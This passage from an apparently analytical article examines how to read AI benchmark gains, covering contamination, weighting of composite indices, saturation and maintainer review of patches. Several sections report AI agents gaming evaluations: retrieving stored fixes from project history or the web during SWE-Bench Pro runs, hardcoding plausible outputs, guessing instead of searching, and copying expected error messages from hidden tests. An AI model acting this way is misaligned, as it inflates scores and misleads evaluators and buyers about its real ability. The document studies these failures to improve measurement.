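Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. Counting the 31 tasks as failures would lower that score to 73.8%. The effect of memorisation could be smaller than this 6.2-point drop, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names from the project's conventions. It could also be larger, because the model may have memorised fixes for tasks with sound tests, where a pass would not look suspicious.

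When comparing models, the number of these tasks that the other model passed matters more than the total. If a competitor passed 16 of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 passed, the other 15 would give GPT-5.2 a 3.0-point advantage, but if the competitor passed all 31, GPT-5.2 would gain no advantage from them. OpenAI did not report how many of these tasks the other two models solved.

### Copying existing fixes during a test

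SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be less contaminated, and OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there. But VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had found agents that passed by reading the stored solution while they worked. They could do this because the test containers included each project's full history of changes. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the finding.

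CAIS also saw agents looking for existing fixes, both in the project history and online. For its published runs, it hid the history until grading and blocked the main site that hosts the projects, but it warns that more capable models may find other ways to get the fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes similar precautions, with no network access and no project history from after the original problem report.

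In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much such copying adds to scores. Jain works on Cursor, a coding tool whose maker also develops a model, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most of the copied fixes came from the public web.

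Jain then reran the models with the project history removed and network access limited to installing software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. This suggests that the restrictions alone did little to lower the score of an agent that was not copying answers, although a model that relies more on online documentation might lose more.

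The share of passes that were copied is much larger than their effect on the score. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes were copied, those passes made up about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points without access to the answers. Opus could evidently solve about three quarters of those tasks without copying. Counting copied passes therefore shows how common copying is, but measuring its effect on a score requires a rerun without access to the answers.

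Jain also found more attempts to copy when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, so changing the scaffold can change contamination even if the model and tasks stay the same. Jain used older copies of the containers, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from theirs.

Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its general and coding indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Datacurve commissioned DeepSWE's 113 tasks instead of taking them from past changes to public projects. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, notes that this gives models less opportunity to memorise the answers or find them during a run. However, DeepSWE's scores are less precise because it has fewer tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The coding index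 has since changed again, and version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, includes neither benchmark.

### Leaks on general benchmarks

An evaluator can cut off the network in a coding test, but not in a test of web research. For benchmarks such as GAIA, the usual defences are to block particular websites and to read the trajectories afterwards.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's trajectories for such behaviour. On AssistantBench, which tests multi-step web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the stored answer, either in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, or in a research paper. That is a small number for an analysis of 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks, but the manual check covered a sample of the trajectories that the model had flagged, so it does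 not measure how many cases the model missed.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that an agent scaffold in τ-bench's official code repository had actual benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and excluded all of that scaffold's results.

That search did not cover GAIA, but an agent could also look up the answers to GAIA's validation set, because they are public. An agent that looked up the answers to five questions it would otherwise have missed would gain 3.0 points. Scores on the 300 questions with secret answers are better protected, so a gain on those questions deserves more weight than an equal gain on the validation set.

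The best-documented correction on a general benchmark involves BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, an improved detection program led Anthropic to revise its scores for Claude Opus 4.6. In the multi-agent version, the program flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

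In the single-agent version, the program flagged three more answers than its predecessor had. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, and the single-agent score also fell by 0.24 points. If Anthropic had treated the 11 multi-agent answers the same way, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so scores at other settings may still include leaked answers.

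A correction of 0.24 points is small compared with a gain of three, but it covers only the leaks that the program detected. The earlier program missed these leaks, so this one may have missed others. Still, agents probably copy less on BrowseComp than on SWE-Bench Pro, because nearly every fix to a public project is online in a predictable place, while the answer to a BrowseComp question is easy to copy only if someone has posted it together with the question. How far the coding results apply to another benchmark depends on how easily an agent can find its answers.

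### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

An agent can also exploit the grader without finding the answer. Kapoor and colleagues saw some agents write plausible output values into their code to pass the tests on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and SciCode, which tests scientific programming. On AssistantBench, some agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Jain describes a coding agent that obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its program.

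These are false passes, like those of the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, but their number depends on the agent as well as the grader. An honest mistake passes only if the tests happen to miss it, but an agent that looks for gaps in the tests will find them more often, so the grader accepts a larger share, *f*, of its wrong results. A newer model that is better at finding such gaps can therefore gain a few points without solving any more tasks.

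Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug would normally use it, and an employer would be pleased. For this reason, Jain accepts that some tests should allow agents to search the web and a project's history. But a score that includes copied fixes will not predict how an agent handles a problem that nobody has solved. Evaluators need to decide in advance which sources are allowed and apply the same rule to both agents.

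### Equal and unequal exposure

Contamination matters most to a comparison when it affects the two agents differently. Suppose an agent can complete a share *p* of the tasks on its own, a share *e* of the tasks has leaked to it, and the leak turns a share *r* of its failures on those tasks into passes. If leaked tasks are as difficult for it as the others, then

score = *p* + *er*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 70%, *e* = 20% and *r* = 50%, the score is 73%. An equally able agent with no exposure scores 70%, so the leak alone produces a three-point gap.

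If both agents are equally exposed, the leak multiplies the true gap by 1 − *er*, which is 0.9 here. Agents that can complete 70% and 73% of the tasks would score 73.0% and 75.7%, so the stronger agent's lead shrinks from 3.0 to 2.7 points. The leak inflates both scores but barely changes the gap between them.

Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, include examples of both situations:

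| Comparison | Lead with access to fixes | Lead without access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7, both at maximum effort | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum over high effort | 8.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Composer 2.5 over Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort | 2.8 points | −4.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.5, both at very high effort | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

The two GPT models lost 3.8 and 3.4 points when they could no longer reach the fixes, so the gap between them barely changed. Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points and Opus 4.6 lost 0.3, so Composer's lead of a few points became a deficit. Exposure can differ even within one model. Opus 4.8 lost more than twice as many points at maximum effort as at high effort. With 300 tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The smaller gaps are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is probably not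 due to chance.

Exposure in training is harder to compare. Two versions of a model from the same developer were probably trained on much of the same data, but the newer one's data may include more copies of the benchmark. Companies collect and filter their data differently, and outsiders can rarely examine it. The same exposure may also help a more capable model more, since it may memorize more of its training data.

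### Comparing old and new tasks

A model cannot have memorised a task written after its training data was collected. For this reason, Anthropic chose the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad for its report on Claude Mythos Preview, since the contest took place after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. But the contest has only six problems, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

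An evaluator can also compare an agent's scores on tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer tasks suggests memorisation, but the newer tasks may simply be harder. This method does not work for current models on SWE-bench Verified, because all 500 tasks date from 2024 or earlier. An agent that searches the web may still find the solution to a new task if someone posted it before the run.

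### Comparing public and hidden tasks

Scale AI divides *SWE-Bench Pro* into 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Morph, a vendor that republishes Scale AI's results, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. Every model scored lower on the private tasks, and the ranking changed.

One would expect a 10-point drop if a model had memorised or copied answers to some of the public tasks, but also if it had no exposure to those answers and the startups' code were harder to work with. A single model's scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

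Comparing two models' drops from public to private tasks is more informative, because both models face the same change in difficulty. Suppose one model drops by 10 points and another by 13. The extra 3 points might come from contamination. With 731 public and 276 private tasks, however, the standard error of that extra drop is about √(1.8² + 3.0²), or 3.5 points. It would have to be about 7 points to be statistically significant, so this comparison cannot detect contamination that adds only a few points to a score, even though that could explain a small gain.

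Harder tasks can also change the gap between two models that are both free of contamination. Claude Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew on the harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 because Opus 4.8's score fell further, which could easily have happened without contamination.

### Rewriting the tasks

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by changing each task just enough to change its answer. Anthropic did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of the questions together with their answers in its training data. It rewrote 100 questions, for example to ask for a different label, or for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

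Anthropic concluded that memorisation had contributed little to the scores, which suggests that a model does not necessarily benefit from every answer in its training data. But this conclusion assumes that the rewritten questions were as hard as the originals. If they were 4 points easier and memorisation added 3 points on the originals, the models would still have scored 1 point higher on the rewritten questions.

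Some benchmarks cannot be changed this way. Anthropic had also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test with university-level questions, in its training data. It could not write enough variants of equal difficulty, so it left the benchmark out of its report. Rewriting an agent task is usually more work than rewriting a question about a chart, because the environment and the grader have to change too.

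### Canary strings and memorisation screens

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in a benchmark's files so that AI developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on at least one of the files, but a model that can't may still have learned the answers from a copy without the string. The original sources of a benchmark's answers don't contain the string either. For example, the fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends putting published benchmarks behind a password as well as filtering strictly for canary strings.

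Memorisation screens look for signs of copying in an agent's answers. For three SWE-bench benchmarks, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted fix with the original fix and estimate the probability that the agent had memorised it. Identical code counted as evidence if there were other natural ways to write it, and so did distinctive comments. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A second, rule-based check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all models and recalculated the scores.

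At its reference setting, the screen removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so if the screen works, memorisation explains less than half of each lead. The same check might have eliminated a three-point lead.

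Part of that reduction may have nothing to do with memorisation. Anthropic found that the older models did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the flagged tasks, as Anthropic suggests, or it may just be better at hard tasks. Either way, removing hard tasks would narrow its lead.

The screen can also miss memorisation. An agent that remembers only the name of a required parameter, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, can write the rest of the fix its own way and look original. Conversely, the screen can flag original code, because two programmers who follow a project's conventions may write nearly identical code by chance. Anthropic tried the full range of settings because of these errors, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every setting.

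### Reading trajectories

Trajectories are the most direct evidence of answers found during a task, because they record each search and each file the agent opened. They are much less useful for detecting contamination in training, which leaves a trace only if the model's output mentions the memorized material. Language models do most of the reading of trajectories and miss some cases. Anthropic's improved program found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as well as those on BrowseComp.

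A reader judging a small gain can start with the tasks on which the two agents' results differ, as when looking for grading errors. If an agent looked up some of the answers, it is better to rerun those tasks with the source blocked, as Anthropic did, than to mark them wrong, since the agent may be able to solve some of them without looking up the answers. Both agents' trajectories need the same inspection, because otherwise only the agent whose passes were checked can lose points.

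### The costs of private test sets

Keeping tasks secret prevents most leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Independent researchers found the faulty answers in GAIA's validation set because they could read the questions. OpenAI's engineers could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tests and fixes were public. A private benchmark with the same faults could produce misleading scores for years.

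The owner of a private test may also have a stake in the result. Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, partly because the tasks in public ones end up in training data. Jain recommends tests based on non-public code, which do make copying harder. But Cursor also uses CursorBench to evaluate its own product, Composer, and outsiders cannot check whether the tasks suit Composer better than its competitors. Anthropic likewise supports its conclusion about Mythos Preview with gains on internal benchmarks that only it can examine.

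As a compromise, designers can publish some tasks and keep the rest private. This works best if they split one pool of tasks at random. Outsiders can then check the public tasks and expect the private ones to have similar faults. Checking SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks reveals less about its private ones, because the two sets come from different projects.

Secret tasks also become less secret as they are used. Each time an evaluator runs a commercial model through its provider's servers, the provider receives the tasks, even if the answers stay with the evaluator. Developers who can submit many times can also keep whichever version scores best, which adapts the agent to tasks they have never read. An independent organisation that holds the tasks and limits submissions can reduce both the conflict of interest and this kind of selection, but it still has to send the tasks to the companies whose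 models it tests.

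## Checking which tasks are included and how they are averaged

Suppose a benchmark covers coding, web research, office work, customer service and data analysis, and each domain counts for a fifth of the score. A new agent scores 15 points higher than its predecessor in coding and the same in the other four domains, so its overall gain is 15/5, or 3 points. A second agent that improved by 3 points in every domain would show the same overall gain, but only the second agent would do better at a company's support desk.

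The size of the gain also depends on how many domains the designers included. The same improvement in coding would raise the overall score by 5 points if coding were one of three domains, and by 1.5 points if it were one of ten.

### How tasks enter a benchmark

Designers usually start with more tasks than they need, which they write, collect from existing records or generate with a program. They then drop the ones that don't suit the benchmark. The telecom part of τ²-bench uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks that a program generated. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 of the 1,699 problem reports that people reviewed.

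Agent benchmarks leave out some kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps the tasks of many agent benchmarks onto two classifications of human work. Together the tasks cover 85.4% of the skills, such as gathering information, but only 56.5% of the occupational domains. An agent could become much better at work in the missing domains without scoring higher on any of these benchmarks.

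Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. GAIA's questions have short, factual answers, so getting better at finding a number in a table raises an agent's score, but getting better at writing reports does not.

Filtering a benchmark's tasks does not always change which agent leads. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared rankings on filtered benchmarks with rankings on the larger sets they came from. Of 276 pairs of systems, 2 were in the opposite order on SWE-bench Verified from their order on the 1,699 reviewed tasks it was drawn from. Random subsets of the same size reversed up to six pairs, so filtering by human review had no detectable effect on the order. But all of these tasks are Python bug fixes, so the result is weak evidence about filters that exclude a whole kind of work.

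### Choosing tasks that a particular model failed

To make a benchmark harder, designers often remove the tasks that existing models can solve, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose an old and a new model each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, including 45 that both solve. If the designers keep only the 40 tasks that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one solves 15, or 37.5%, although the two did equally well on the original 100.

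Running the old model again would narrow the gap, because some of its failures were due to chance. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on average, with a variance of 0.113 between attempts at the same task. If designers kept only the tasks it failed in one run, it would solve about 0.113/0.656, or 17%, of them in the next, an apparent gain of 17 points from the same agent.

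Many designers use a panel of models, rather than a single model, to decide which questions to drop. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score if designers use the same answers for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when one more correct answer would remove the question, and in that case the question stays only if the model fails it.

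Li estimated the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A panel member lost 4.1 points with eight models on the panel and 0.4 points with 96. Members of eight-model panels still lost 1.2 points when Li scored them on answers to a differently worded prompt, which had not been used in the vote. The panel's makeup also affected related models. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models in that line scored 0.7 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

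The released MMLU-Pro questions show a similar pattern. On the original questions that MMLU-Pro kept, five of the eight filter models scored on average 1.7 points lower than models of similar ability that were not used in the filter. The differences ranged from 5.4 points worse for Llama-2-13b to 1.1 points better for Yi-6B. People also reviewed the questions after the filtering, so the filter may not be the only cause.

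The proof about a model's own vote also applies to agent benchmarks, but Li's experiments did not include agents, so the size of the penalty could be quite different. A reader should be most cautious when a company builds a benchmark from its previous model's failures and then reports a gain over that model.

Keeping only the tasks a model fails also concentrates faulty tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are impossible and a model solves 70% of the others. It fails 285 sound tasks and all 50 impossible ones, so the share of impossible tasks rises from 5% to about 15%. Similarly, when Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding tests against 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, the filter kept a disproportionate share of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. The ranking of models also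 varied with the model they filtered against.

### Removing tasks that every leading model solves

As with the disputed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out tasks that all the compared models solve widens the gaps between their scores without adding evidence. CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, has 70 problems. Its hard subset leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If one of those seven models leads another by 2 points on the full test, it leads by 3.5 points on the remaining 40.

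Removing the 30 problems can also change how a model outside that group ranks. If the model failed three of them, it would lose 4.3 points on the full test and none on the hard subset.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers dropped two tasks that every agent solved from version 4.0, and another two because of refusals. On the 74-task version, an agent that completed the second pair would have gained 2.7 points over one that refused them, a lead that disappears in version 4.0.

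### Averaging by task, by domain and by benchmark

Averaging by task gives every task the same weight, so a domain with more tasks counts for more. Averaging by domain means calculating a score for each domain and then averaging those scores. A composite index averages the scores of whole benchmarks in the same way.

How the questions are averaged can reverse a small lead. In *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.6 points when every question counts equally. If each of GAIA's three difficulty levels counted for a third, Sonnet would lead by 2.7 points, with 63.2% to Opus's 60.5%. That average would be less precise, because each of the 26 hardest questions would be worth 1.3 points instead of 0.6.

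Weights can have the same effect. Suppose agent A scores 80% in coding and 50% in web work, while agent B scores 70% and 62%. With equal weights, A averages 65% and B 66%, so B leads by 1 point. If coding counts for 60%, A scores 68% and B 66.8%, and B trails by 1.2 points. For a coding weight of *w*, B's lead in points is

12(1 − *w*) − 10*w* = 12 − 22*w*

It reaches zero when *w* is about 55%, so a buyer only needs to know roughly whether coding makes up more than 55% of the work.

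*StoreBench* (2026), in which agents run an online shop, reports that changing the score's weights reverses the order of two models. The standard score weights business results at 70%, reliability at 20% and continuity at 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points under those weights, but trails it by 1.1 points when business results count for 50% and reliability for 40%. The top four models keep their places under both sets of weights.

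Rankings are sometimes less sensitive than this. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests agents on financial tasks, averages nine metrics. Leaving out any one of them reverses the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models and never changes the top three. In *CogArena* (2026), where agents take part in psychology experiments, four weightings give the same ranking, but the choice of sessions can change scores a great deal. One model's score rises from 26.4 to 48.3 if the average covers only the sessions in which its behaviour could be measured.

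*BenchScope* (2026) tested a composite of six question-answering benchmarks with 10,000 sets of random weights. The leading model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The ranking had many close competitors because it included more than 4,500 models, so a comparison of ten agents would probably be more stable. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. Two of the six benchmarks gave nearly the same information, with a correlation of 0.96, so the composite in effect counted that information twice.

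An arithmetic mean also lets a large gain on a few tests make up for many small losses. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compared ways of combining scores and found the arithmetic mean among the easiest to manipulate by training for particular tests. The mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats each of the others, was harder to manipulate, but adding or removing one model can change the order of two others.

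### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for 25%. Dividing a test's weight by its number of tasks gives the value of one task, if the agent solves it in every attempt:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight | One task, in index points |
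|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 15% | (rating from comparisons) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% | 0.25 |
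| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | 0.003 (accuracy only) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.01 |

One CritPt problem counts as much in the index as 75 questions from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. If the index weighted every question equally, AA-Omniscience would make up more than half of it.

Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for version 4.2 of the index by repeating the tests more than ten times with certain models. That interval doesn't include the error from having few tasks. In the current version, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests together have only 176 tasks but 35% of the weight. If a model solves about half of these tasks, with one attempt at each, their small number alone gives the index a standard error of about 1.3 points. Repeated attempts reduce that only slightly. If the difference between two models'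 scores on the same tasks has about the same standard error, a two-point lead may not carry over to other tasks of the same kind.

Models with very different abilities can also get the same overall score. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with an index of 26.0 and category scores of 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general knowledge, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

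Changing the tests in an index can create a gap between two models that have not changed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis at first found "similar performance" to GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped a science test, and Astra led by 4 points. Within days, version 4.3 adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, and Astra's lead grew to 6 points, 53 to 47.

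The component results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 9 September show where the 6 points came from. Astra scored 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, so this added 1.9 points to the index. Its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, fell from 92% to 51%. This has a weight of 5% and added another 2.1 points. About two thirds of the lead therefore came from components with 15% of the weight. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

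Artificial Analysis says it had been planning the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during major releases. Harder tasks and more private test sets are sensible improvements. Still, the changes came after the first Astra results, and other reasonable changes might have produced a smaller or larger lead. The results on each test are better evidence of how the two models differ than the total score from any one version of the index.

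### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, has no fixed weights. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, although most models have results on only some of them. It fits one statistical model to all the available scores and estimates a capability *C* for each language model, along with a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. The expected score is a logistic curve:

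expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model gets a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks, and benchmarks that distinguish better between models influence it more.

Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 3 on this scale is not a gain of three percentage points. On the logistic curve relating capability to benchmark scores, a rise from 93% to 96% on one benchmark represents about five times as large an increase in capability as a rise from 50% to 53%. But scores near 100% vary little over a wide range of capabilities, so they contribute little information.

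A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value, so two models' values can be based on largely different tests. Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only favourable ones. Epoch AI reduces this risk by adding results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards. New data can also slightly change the values of old models, because Epoch AI refits everything together.

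Epoch AI publishes lower and upper confidence bounds for each model's ECI. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a third-party page by aidanvyas that uses the index, describes the range as a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data would be. The index also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, which can show that a model's abilities are uneven. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 has a mathematics ECI of 160.

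### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best agents. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. Developers of composite indices respond by replacing the saturated tests, which lowers every model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an index of 63 in August but listed the same model at 51 in version 4.3.

Saturation can begin well below 100%. In April 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified each solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks, yet the benchmark can no longer rank them. Dong and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring is part of the problem because it hides how good a successful result was. In Terminal-Bench 2.0's query-optimize task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time but records only whether it is below a threshold. A query that barely meets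 the threshold gets the same score as one that is ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues tested this argument on ALE-Bench, which has 40 programming contests in which participants look for the best solution they can find. The official score, based on contest performance, separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, the top ten became a single tier. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the runs still differed in quality.

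They then gave graded credit with the formula

credit = log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base)

where *J* is the contest score, *J*_base is that of a bottom-quartile human and *J*_ref is that of the median human. Credit cannot fall below 0 or exceed 3. If the two human scores are 1,000 and 2,000, for example, a run that scores 2,000 gets a credit of 1 and one that scores 4,000 gets 2.

Graded credit restored the three tiers. Partial credit capped at the median human level still produced only one, so the tiers depended on how far the runs exceeded that level. With only 40 problems, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but graded credit produced at least two in 99.6% of random resamples of the problems, while pass/fail produced one in all of them.

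A higher pass mark did not work as well. When Dong and colleagues set it at the contest winner's level, models from 2026 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark distinguishes between agents near that level but does little to distinguish between agents that are all far above it or all far below it.

Graded credit was less useful on other benchmarks:

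| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, partial credit up to the reference | Tiers, graded credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

On SWE-fficiency, where agents make real programs run faster, partial credit for results below the expert's helped most. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the leading agents, and a few extreme values made the graded score less precise. Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, so graded credit could add little. Giving credit for results beyond the reference seems to help mainly when many agents already reach it.

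Most general benchmarks offer less scope for this kind of credit. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks base the pass mark on a measured quantity, but none of the 30 OSWorld-Verified tasks and 20 τ²-bench tasks they sampled do. A flight change, for example, is either correct or not. Evaluators can still give credit for completed parts of a job, as AutomationBench-AA does, but this is a different measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on that benchmark in September but completed only 41.6% of the workflows, so a three-point gain in partial credit may include few additional finished jobs.

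### Results to ask for

Scores by domain and difficulty, with the number of tasks in each group, show whether a gain is broad or comes from one area. Scores for small groups are imprecise, and with many groups, one will probably show a large gain by chance. In the example with five domains, the 15-point gain in coding would mean three more tasks solved if each domain had 20 tasks. How the designers filtered the tasks also matters, as does whether they used either agent, or an earlier version of it, in the filtering.

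Scores that exclude suspect tasks are useful if the evaluator checked for faults in the same way for both agents. Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks, and each fails six faulty tasks that the other passes. If the developer inspects only the new agent's failures and removes its six faulty tasks, the new agent scores 70/94, or 74.5%, and the old one 64/94, or 68.1%. If the developer removes all twelve faulty tasks, both score 64/88, or 72.7%. Someone who doesn't know the agents' results should therefore decide which tasks to remove.

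The most useful weight to know is the one at which the lead disappears, such as the 55% for coding. If there are more than two domains, the evaluator can recalculate the lead with several plausible sets of weights chosen in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes ready-made sets, which weight capabilities by how often they appear in a particular profession's work. In its finance and accounting index, for instance, agentic knowledge work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. If one agent scores higher in every domain, no choice of weights can reverse the order.

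## Judging what an established gain means in practice

Suppose further testing confirms that agent B from the earlier example is 3 points better than agent A, with no help from leaked answers or a lenient grader. A buyer still doesn't know how much more useful B is, because the practical value of a 3-point gain can vary widely.

### The same gain at 50% and at 90%

An agent that improves from 50% to 53% removes 6% of its failures. One that improves from 90% to 93% removes 30%, because it was failing only ten tasks per hundred. If people redo every failed task, both gains save them three tasks per hundred. But the second gain frees almost a third of the people who do that work, while the first frees only about one in 17.

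The difference grows when a job consists of several tasks in a row. Suppose a job has ten steps, each as hard as a benchmark task, and any failed step ruins the job. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps finishes 35% of jobs (0.9¹⁰), and one that succeeds on 93% finishes 48%. At 50% or 53%, an agent finishes fewer than one job in 500. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better.

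The argument is weaker when many of the remaining tasks are broken. Suppose five of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every honest solution. An agent that scores 90% without passing any of those five has five sound tasks left to solve. If it then gains three points on sound tasks, it removes 60% of its real failures, but it removes none if it gains them on broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests accept.

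### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

Users may also have higher standards than the grader. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested this on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches from a pool of 95 of the benchmark's tasks and said whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch.

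The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. With 47 patches, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the corrected figure in this example could easily be 45% or 56%. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty.

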